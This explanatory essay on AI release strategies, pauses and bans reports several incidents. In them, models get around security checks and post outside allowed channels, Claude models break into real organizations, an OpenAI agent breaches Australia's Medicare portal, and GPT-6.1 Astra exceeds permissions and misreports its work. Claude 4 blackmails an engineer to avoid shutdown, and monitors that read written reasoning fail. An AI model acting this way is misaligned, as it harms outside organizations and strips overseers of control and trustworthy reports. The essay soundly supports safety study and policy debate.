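| Training a more capable model | Whether alignment methods still work | Little, if the model can't act outside its training |
| Testing it in isolation | How it handles situations that testers think of | Little, unless it escapes or hides its faults |
| Using it inside the company | How it behaves during long, real tasks | Damage the company's systems or corrupt the next model |
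| Releasing it to selected users | How it behaves in unfamiliar settings | Harm those users and people they deal with |
| Releasing it to everyone | Rare faults and unexpected kinds of misuse | Harm people anywhere, with no way to recall a model they can download |

Belrose's argument about feedback supports the first stages, because alignment researchers need capable models to experiment on. The argument doesn't require anyone to sell those models. The best arguments for public release are that criminals and ordinary users will do things no tester thought of, and that society needs time to adapt. Both are strong arguments for releasing a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but much weaker ones for releasing a model whose first serious misuse could cause a pandemic.

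OpenAI accepts that a future model might be too risky for ordinary release. It might then test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only what the model produces. For example, a company could sell a drug its AI designed while keeping the AI to itself. The public would get some of the benefit accelerationists care about most, with much less exposure to the model.

Restricting release, or promising to do it carefully, wouldn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, because the critical try they describe can happen inside the company before release. A model able to overpower people might escape during a test, or sabotage the next model while helping to build it. They therefore want to stop companies from building such a model at all.

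Money also connects the stages. Companies pay for the next model with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue, so a firm that could build but not sell might soon stop building. Accelerationists can reasonably argue that a ban on release would therefore also reduce safety research on advanced models. But a government or a group of companies could fund research on an unreleased model if they thought it was worth the cost.

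### How suddenly the danger could grow

Belrose and Yudkowsky agree that people would have little chance to correct a superintelligence that appeared suddenly. Belrose considers such a jump unlikely because each further improvement requires a much larger increase in computing power. If AI improves gradually, developers can use a well-tested model to help supervise its slightly more capable successor. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) instead predicts that superintelligence will soon follow human-level AI.

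Amodei's evidence partly supports each side. He reports that AI's abilities have increased smoothly over many years, but also says that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and might be able to build its own successor within one or two years. Even smooth progress could then become very fast.

The alignment researcher who imagined many Bobs estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples each year. Suppose the first clearly deceptive models can do a day's work on their own, and that an AI would have to be able to do a working year's worth, about 250 days, before it could overpower people. Task length would have to quadruple about four times to get from one to the other, which would take four years at the current pace, or one year if AI research sped up until task length quadrupled every three months. A company with a new model every three months would have about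 16 generations to learn from in the first case and 4 in the second. Task length is a crude measure of danger, but the example shows how much a faster pace could reduce the opportunities to learn.

An AI's opportunities can change suddenly even when its abilities improve gradually. Yudkowsky compares this to the German invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the Ardennes forest one battalion at a time, but France couldn't rebuild its defenses between battalions. Similarly, a small improvement might turn a hopeless attempt to escape human control into a promising one, and an AI that had always behaved well might then misbehave. Gradual progress helps most if dangerous tendencies appear while the AI is still easy to stop.

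Carlsmith argues that people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over, for instance by improving defenses against hacking and spreading power widely. He thinks groups of AIs would be harder to protect against, because people would probably need some AIs to restrain others. Those AIs might cooperate against humans, or many of them might seek power at about the same time without coordinating. Amodei points out that companies train their models in similar ways, so their safeguards could fail together.

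A badly designed pause could make progress more sudden. Belrose expected chips to keep getting cheaper, with computing power per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. After a ten-year pause, the same budget would buy 2^(10/2.5), or 16, times as much computing power, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. This is a serious objection to pausing AI while chips keep improving and then lifting every limit at once. It is weaker against a pause that also covers chips or ends in stages.

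In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus says one of the three questions is what happens before the first superhuman AI. A commenter on *The Problem* guessed that a three-year period of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Anyone who accepts that guess should care a great deal about whether the period will last three years or three months.

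Developers can study how well lessons from one model apply to the next without building anything capable of taking over. Before training each new model, they could write down which faults they expect and which existing safeguards they think will still work, then publish how those predictions turned out. If the predictions kept coming true as models became much more capable, there would be more reason to share Belrose's optimism. Frequent wrong predictions would be a reason to slow down while the consequences were still survivable.

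## What released AI systems taught their makers

AI companies' accounts of several failures that surprised them show how learning by building has gone so far. Some failures appeared in tests, some while a model was working inside the company, and some only after the public had it. To show that AI becomes safe through use, accelerationists need cases in which use revealed something that testing could not, and in which what was learned justified any harm done.

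### Early releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a text for a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company feared misuse, so at first it released only a small version and let some news outlets try a demonstration of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

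In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI blamed its caution over GPT-2 on its old belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had helped plan the release, replied that none of the caution was based on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He was more worried that the company now put the burden of proof on people with concerns, treating those concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that its approach was "otherwise, just keep shipping".

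Brundage was defending his own work, but the order of the releases supports him. GPT-2's harmless record also doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. People waited nine months for a model of little practical use, and OpenAI could watch how they used the smaller versions before publishing one it could never recall. Delaying a model that could treat patients for that long would do much more harm, and it would be riskier to skip the delay if a model could help someone attack a hospital.

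OpenAI kept more control over GPT-3. From June 2020 it let selected developers use the model through an online service, so it could watch for misuse and cut people off. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first listed author, describes the results. The company had prepared mainly for political propaganda, but the hundreds of people and groups it stopped were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

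As a precaution, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that such limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

Laboratory tests could hardly have revealed all this, because the misuse depended on what outside users wanted to do. Existing academic tests didn't help much. Some measured only one kind of bias, and others used multiple-choice questions when real users asked for paragraphs. OpenAI built its own tools to detect harmful text and also used them to clean the training data for later models.

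GPT-3's release also showed that safety research could be profitable. Developers greatly preferred versions that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions, using research that began as work on long-term alignment. But OpenAI warned that safety and profit would not always coincide, since more powerful systems would often take longer to test. GPT-3 is good evidence for accelerationists because the harms were small and the company could respond to them. However, it is evidence for releasing a system as OpenAI did, to a small, monitored group that grew as the company became more confident.

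### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people excessively, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update but recognized the problem only when users reported it, according to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a post by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of models. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

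Testing could have caught this fault. OpenAI acknowledged the following month that some of its expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update despite the testers' concerns because its other measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

One of the changes had made more use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. This is close to the failure John Wentworth described, in which training rewards answers that merely look good. The public exposed the fault quickly because anyone could see it in an ordinary conversation and post an example. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and those who received bad advice had not agreed to be part of an experiment. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to block a launch over this kind of problem.

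### A model that kept trying

The long-running model that OpenAI suspended in 2026 had already disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. It could work on a problem for a very long time without help, but this persistence also caused trouble. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a security restriction, while this one often looked for a way around it.

In one exercise, the model was told to report its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The public contest it was working on called for entries on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model posted its results there despite restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and kept trying after a security check blocked it. It told the user that it was getting around the check.

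Each step in such a task can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The company also turned the incidents into new tests. After finding that its models grew worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, it trained the model to remember them.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out first. The replay is also a weak test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention after restoring access, but its report covered only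 several weeks.

OpenAI had designed its existing tests for shorter tasks, so longer tests before internal use might have revealed the persistence. Most of the harm was to the company itself, which lost time and had to do extra work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries credited it. This technique was useful, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

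### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

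All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each one, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

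Anthropic first explained these as mainly operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted possible harm more readily but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown individual results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

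The first account of the cause was wrong, as it had been with the Comet airliner. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. They conceded that they had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

An internal research model had seemed to behave better. It broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped once it realized they were real, which was the behavior Anthropic most wanted to see. When the researchers reran the incident, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

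The faulty internet connection doesn't fully explain the behavior. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions in one of its exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

These break-ins were rare, mostly because the circumstances in which they happened were rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six of those records, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The low overall failure rate therefore revealed little about how the model would behave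 in those circumstances.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30 percent of the recreated cases. That is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, five of them would still have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one harmful action. The models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped in a real environment.

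Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. It could not find a single cause in the training, although extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because that reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that nothing was real. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior.

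### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or patients' records.

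The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get data from another health agency, then enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
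| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email, so the government was slow too. But OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before it sent the email. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long". The delay was also a security risk, because the weakness was still there in September and for 12 weeks anyone else who found it could have used it.

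The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company found the breach afterward by searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. A monitor watching the agent at the time might have stopped it. OpenAI could also have used an offline copy of such a portal to test how the agent responded to a refusal.

The breach also affects how to read OpenAI's July account, which presented the company's long-running model as a success for limited, monitored use, with problems caught before wider access. When OpenAI gave that account, another of its internal runs had already entered a government system, and the Australians would not learn of it for almost two months.

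### A model held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions and accurately reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

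OpenAI's agents had exceeded their permissions several times that summer, so the company may have been applying a recent lesson. Testing caught the failure and OpenAI acted on it, as Bostrom's model of testing requires. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But a newer version had become worse at two things that matter a great deal for safety, so developers can't assume that each model will be safer than the last.

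### Where each lesson came from

| Case | Where the failure or lesson appeared | What the company learned | Could testing have shown it? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged public release | Little misuse followed | No, it depended on users | People who waited for the full model |
| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Limited release | Misuse was more varied than feared | Mostly not | People exposed to spam and abuse |
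| GPT-4o, 2025 | Public release | Pleasing users can mean flattering them | Yes | Users |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Internal use | Safeguards must follow whole tasks | Partly, with longer tests | Mostly OpenAI |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Hacking tests | Models can explain away signs of real harm | Yes, in a properly isolated test | Outside organizations |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Internal run | An agent may turn to a new target after a refusal | Probably, with a copy of a portal | The Australian government |
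| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Pre-release tests | A newer model can be less trustworthy | Yes, and it did | OpenAI and its customers |

Release to outsiders was hardest to replace with in-house testing for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because developers needed to learn what people would do with the models. In the later cases, they needed to learn how the model itself would behave, and could at least have looked for the answer in-house. These cases therefore support the accelerationist premise about learning by use more strongly for misuse than for alignment. However, the right test is easier to identify after a failure, and developers sometimes learn what to test from use.

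Keeping a model unreleased did not protect outsiders either. The Claude break-ins and the Medicare breach harmed organizations that had no part in the experiments and had not agreed to the risk. A rule that covered only public release would not have prevented these incidents.

### Whether the lessons carry over

A company that fixes one failure hopes the fix will also work in situations it hasn't tried and in more capable models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He warned that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ significantly from earlier ones.

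Anthropic has studied one such fix in detail. In 2025 it found that its Claude 4 models, when placed in a fictional workplace scenario, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and compared several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, with very few examples of Claude acting on its own with email or other tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave, including science fiction in which they behave badly. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often in one test when the story gave the AI a different name.

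The researchers gave versions of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and then tested them on dilemmas that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
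| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped only a little on their own but a great deal when they gave the reasons. The advice was the most surprising success, because it worked with about a twenty-eighth as much text even though the AI in those conversations was only talking to someone and had no chance to misbehave itself. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the rate of misbehavior rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

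Two of these methods, training on similar dilemmas and training on advice, did equally well on the test dilemmas. On a broader set of automated audits, the model trained on advice did best, while training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar dilemmas. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A narrow fix can therefore do harm, because it removes the warning sign and leaves most of the problem.

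Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Examples of good behavior may not be enough to train a model, because any set of examples fits more than one general rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about the principles they should follow before training them on such examples. Models trained on the same examples could still adopt different values, depending on which principles they had read about. Developers may not know which rule a model has learned until it is used in a new situation.

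There is less evidence about stronger models. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements when the company used the methods in its larger models, but did not systematically measure how the effect changed with scale.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, offer more direct evidence. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This supports Nora Belrose's view that developers can use AI to help supervise its successors. But all ten failures already had public tests,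 whereas the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved behavior nobody had thought to test for. A larger model may also differ from a smaller one in more than size, for example by being better at recognizing tests.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was gloomier. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work toward research that can help with safety now. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than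 that of an earlier model. Developers could therefore lose one of their main ways of learning from failures as models become more capable.

Lindsey's judgment is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some training carried over well and some hardly at all. The break-ins show how much dangerous behavior can remain after a successful fix. Anthropic has used the new methods in its production models since Opus 4.5, yet the later Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still attacked real systems. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that their tests could not rule out other dangerous behavior. So some lessons carry over between situations, but developers can't yet reliably predict which ones will.

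### Two readings of the same record

An accelerationist can see a working process in this record. Companies found faults while the damage was still limited, and usually responded with new tests, training or monitors. When Anthropic recreated the break-in, its newer models did much better, and OpenAI held back a model that failed. After one company made a disclosure, another did the same within days, and Anthropic drew on an OpenAI incident in designing its new tests. That is the kind of shared learning Kenneth Arrow described in manufacturing. The record also fits Belrose's point that some problems appear only in more capable models, since GPT-4 could not work alone for ten hours.

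Safety advocates point out that the companies' tests kept missing problems and that the harm was growing. People misused GPT-3 to produce spam, while the agents of 2026 entered a government portal and a security company's database. The people affected sometimes learned about it months later. In 2025, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public." Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's experiment with planted faults, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones.

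The disagreement is partly about whether failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of harmful actions from 80 to 30 percent, as in Anthropic's simulation. If people put the model in such situations as often as before, total expected harm falls only if the average harmful action does less than about 2.7 times as much damage. If companies run ten times as many agents, break-ins could increase even after a large improvement in the model. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether total harm is rising or falling.

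Anthropic doubts that learning is keeping up. It wrote that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and it supports pacing AI development in a coordinated, verifiable way. A company that profits from building AI has some reason not to say this, although a leading company might also gain if its competitors had to slow down.

Both readings depend heavily on what companies chose to publish. Companies may leave out embarrassing failures, miss others, and have reasons to advertise frightening ones. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocked Anthropic's disclosure as a boast that its models were better hackers than OpenAI's. The published cases can't show how often AI systems fail or whether failures are becoming more common, though a law requiring companies to report incidents could help.

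Evidence that outsiders can check deserves more weight. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 break-in and agreed to give METR access to its employees and a wide range of internal records. In the Medicare case, a senator's request led the Australian government to release the correspondence. Without that correspondence, the public would know much less about how long OpenAI waited.

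## What safety advocates propose instead, and the replies

Few safety advocates want to stop AI altogether. Most of their proposals are meant to keep its present benefits, and as much learning from real systems as possible, while lowering the chance of a disaster that nobody could correct. The proposals range from paying for better vaccines to banning superintelligence worldwide, so an argument that succeeds against one may fail against the others.

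### Building the defenses first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed speeding up inventions that protect people and slowing those that endanger them, which he called differential technological development. He doubted that people could stop technology for good, but thought they could change the order in which inventions arrive.

Suppose a tool that lets amateurs design dangerous viruses will exist in four years, but factories that can produce a new vaccine within weeks will take seven, leaving people exposed for three years. Building the factories two years sooner would cut this to one year without delaying anything, while getting both inventions a year earlier would leave it at three. Accelerationists can answer that doubling the speed of all progress would halve the gap. But the danger would then begin in two years instead of four, and AI might not speed up both inventions equally, since much of the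 work of designing a virus happens on a computer, while factories require physical construction.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal in November 2023 in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He called it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He wants faster work on indoor air filters and germ-killing lamps, vaccines, and software that is harder to hack. He also wants control of these technologies spread widely, because he fears a world dictatorship as well as a runaway AI.

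Accelerationists have little reason to oppose d/acc, since it delays almost nothing. Its main weakness is that inventors can't always tell which technologies are defensive. An AI that finds software flaws can help the owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them, depending on who uses it first. Better air filters would also do little against a superintelligence that could find another way to attack. Buterin seems to accept that defenses might not be enough. In 2025 he suggested building large AI chips so that they need weekly approval from international bodies to keep running. Governments could then cut the world's AI computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two in an emergency.

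### Outside tests before release

Companies already release models in stages, but they mostly choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the US Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked for more scrutiny of models before companies use them internally, which matters because the Medicare breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

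This proposal delays only the use of models, not their training. If testing takes two months and the company continues its research in the meantime, the public gets each model two months late. These delays don't accumulate, so after ten models the public is still two months behind. Testing before internal use could cause longer delays, because companies use each model to help build the next one. If every generation had to wait for the previous one to pass testing, ten generations could take up to 20 months longer.

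Developers would still learn from real users, a few at first and then more, but outside testers can miss faults just as companies do.

### Pausing when a model becomes dangerous

Under a conditional pause, developers agree in advance on a level of danger. If a model reaches it, they stop building more capable ones until they can show that the risk is under control. For example, the trigger might be a model that can carry out 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and survive there, with 80 percent reliability. Ten such steps in a row would all succeed only 11 percent of the time, so a model at this level would still usually fail, and the rule would stop development with some room for error.

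Supporters prefer this to an immediate pause mainly because it would come later. Researchers could keep experimenting on the most capable model below the limit, or one just over it, instead of being stuck with GPT-4, as Belrose feared in 2023. More people might also accept the pause if they had seen evidence of danger, and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

One supporter of a pause argues that its value depends on whether alignment methods that work on one model also work on the next. If they don't, humanity is in serious trouble with or without a pause, but if they do, extra time with the current model is valuable because researchers can find good methods without rushing out a new product. This is a good reply to the claim that a pause would cut researchers off from evidence. But if methods carry over reliably, Belrose's plan of improving AI step by step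 also looks safer, so the argument makes a stronger case that a pause would help than that one is necessary.

The choice of trigger matters. If governments had agreed in 2023 to halt development when an AI broke into a real organization's systems without permission, the halt would have begun in the summer of 2026, but the incidents described so far would not have triggered it if the agreement had also required that the break-in cause a death. A dangerous model might also hide its abilities during the test, and development would then continue when it most needed to stop.

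### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares think that any test that could detect the real danger might come too late. They want governments to forbid anyone from building superintelligence and to put the chips that could train it in places that international inspectors can monitor. In their book, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without such monitoring. They would also outlaw research that makes AI training more efficient and have governments destroy an illegal data center by force if diplomacy failed.

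Systems built for one job, such as driving or reading scans, could continue under supervision. The ban would delay the general-purpose agents that Barnett expects to bring most of the gains, perhaps for decades. If it lasted 20 years, and AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that time, about 1.2 billion people would die, or 15 percent of those now alive. Counting only people alive today, the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 15 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. Yudkowsky and Soares could easily justify the ban on this basis, because they think extinction is very likely without it. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could not, even if the ban removed all of it, unless AI would have prevented less than a third of the deaths or future generations also counted.

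### Whether the work would move abroad

Belrose expects any realistic pause to leave out some countries. Researchers who care least about safety would move there or work remotely for foreign companies, and governments outside the pause would invest more to overtake the countries that paused. The most capable AI would then come from less careful developers.

How strong this objection is depends on how far ahead the pausing developers are. If the best developer outside the pause is six months behind, a six-month pause lets it catch up, but not build a more capable model than already exists. A two-year pause would put it ahead for about 18 months. Catching up could take longer than six months, because developers who are behind learn partly by copying those ahead, or less time if talented researchers moved to the developer outside the pause.

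The same objection now shapes American policy. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Two days later, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His allies called the companies' concerns exaggerated or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead, but it doesn't show that the companies are wrong about the danger.

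The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the United States and China to slow down together. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) found that neither government was interested. After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). So the objection remains strong against a long pause in one country, though an agreement now looks slightly less remote.

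Barnett compares a global pause to the failed effort to abolish tax havens, in which any country that defects gets rich. The comparison is imperfect because a government that builds an uncontrollable AI endangers its own people, while a tax haven gains at other countries' expense. That danger deters only governments that believe in it, and Belrose doubts that all of them can be persuaded. A treaty would therefore depend on evidence that convinces officials in both Beijing and Washington.

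### What happens when a pause ends

Better training methods would add to the sudden jump that Belrose expects from cheaper chips when a pause ends. Barnett cites an estimate from image recognition that such methods halve the computing power needed every nine months. If that trend and Belrose's rate for chips both continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000.

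That figure is almost certainly too low, because researchers who couldn't run large experiments would probably discover better methods more slowly. Governments could reduce the jump by also restricting chips and research, or by ending the pause in stages. Belrose doubts that they would end it carefully, because lifting the pause would be a political fight. A conditional pause would be less exposed to the problem if it came later and was shorter.

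### Enforcement and permanence

Stopping chips and research from improving requires more control over people, which is Barnett's main objection. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to prevent it must watch more and more people. Barnett expects that 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost about $1 million when he wrote in 2023, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. If chip prices kept falling at Belrose's rate, the same computation would cost about $4,000 after 20 years. Inspectors can find a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would need to search homes and offices to find a $4,000 computer. Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and that the habits of such a state could outlast the pause.

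Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above the same figure, 10²⁴ operations. It would also restrict research, partly so that training continues to require enough computing power for inspectors to detect. This would reduce the need for mass surveillance, but only by limiting what scientists may study and publish. A shorter pause would need less surveillance and fewer limits on research. For a year or two, governments could mostly watch large data centers and the few companies that make advanced chips, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material without running the countries they visit.

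A world without a pause could also end in tyranny, if one company or government controlled a superintelligence that nobody else could match. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. He doesn't think the evidence shows that such a catastrophe is imminent, so he and supporters of a ban disagree largely about the size of the risk.

He also worries that a temporary pause would never end. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, then decided to close all of them. The last shut down in 2023. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963. But scientists lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA after seven months, and the United States lifted a 2014 pause in funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent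 chance of restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

These examples show that a pause can become permanent, but that isn't always bad, since few people want to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. For AI, Barnett's best argument is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so a pause that legally required proof might last forever. The NIH avoided this problem with recombinant DNA by relaxing its rules as test results came in, without waiting for proof. Lawmakers could also make a pause expire unless they voted to renew it, though they might keep renewing it out of fear.

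### A position outside both camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that both sides pay too much attention to how capable AI becomes. They accept that AI will transform society and will probably keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They say company leaders who promise a century of progress in a few years overlook this, as do critics who see slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe.

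They also criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, for example by opposing driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether researchers could run some tests by computer and whether regulators could work differently. This argument develops *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

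Accelerationists can welcome much of this, but it weakens their case against a pause, since briefly delaying a model does less harm when hospitals and regulators are the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend a pause either, though they grant that slowing change can provide useful time. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so, much like Buterin, they give higher priority to resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents.

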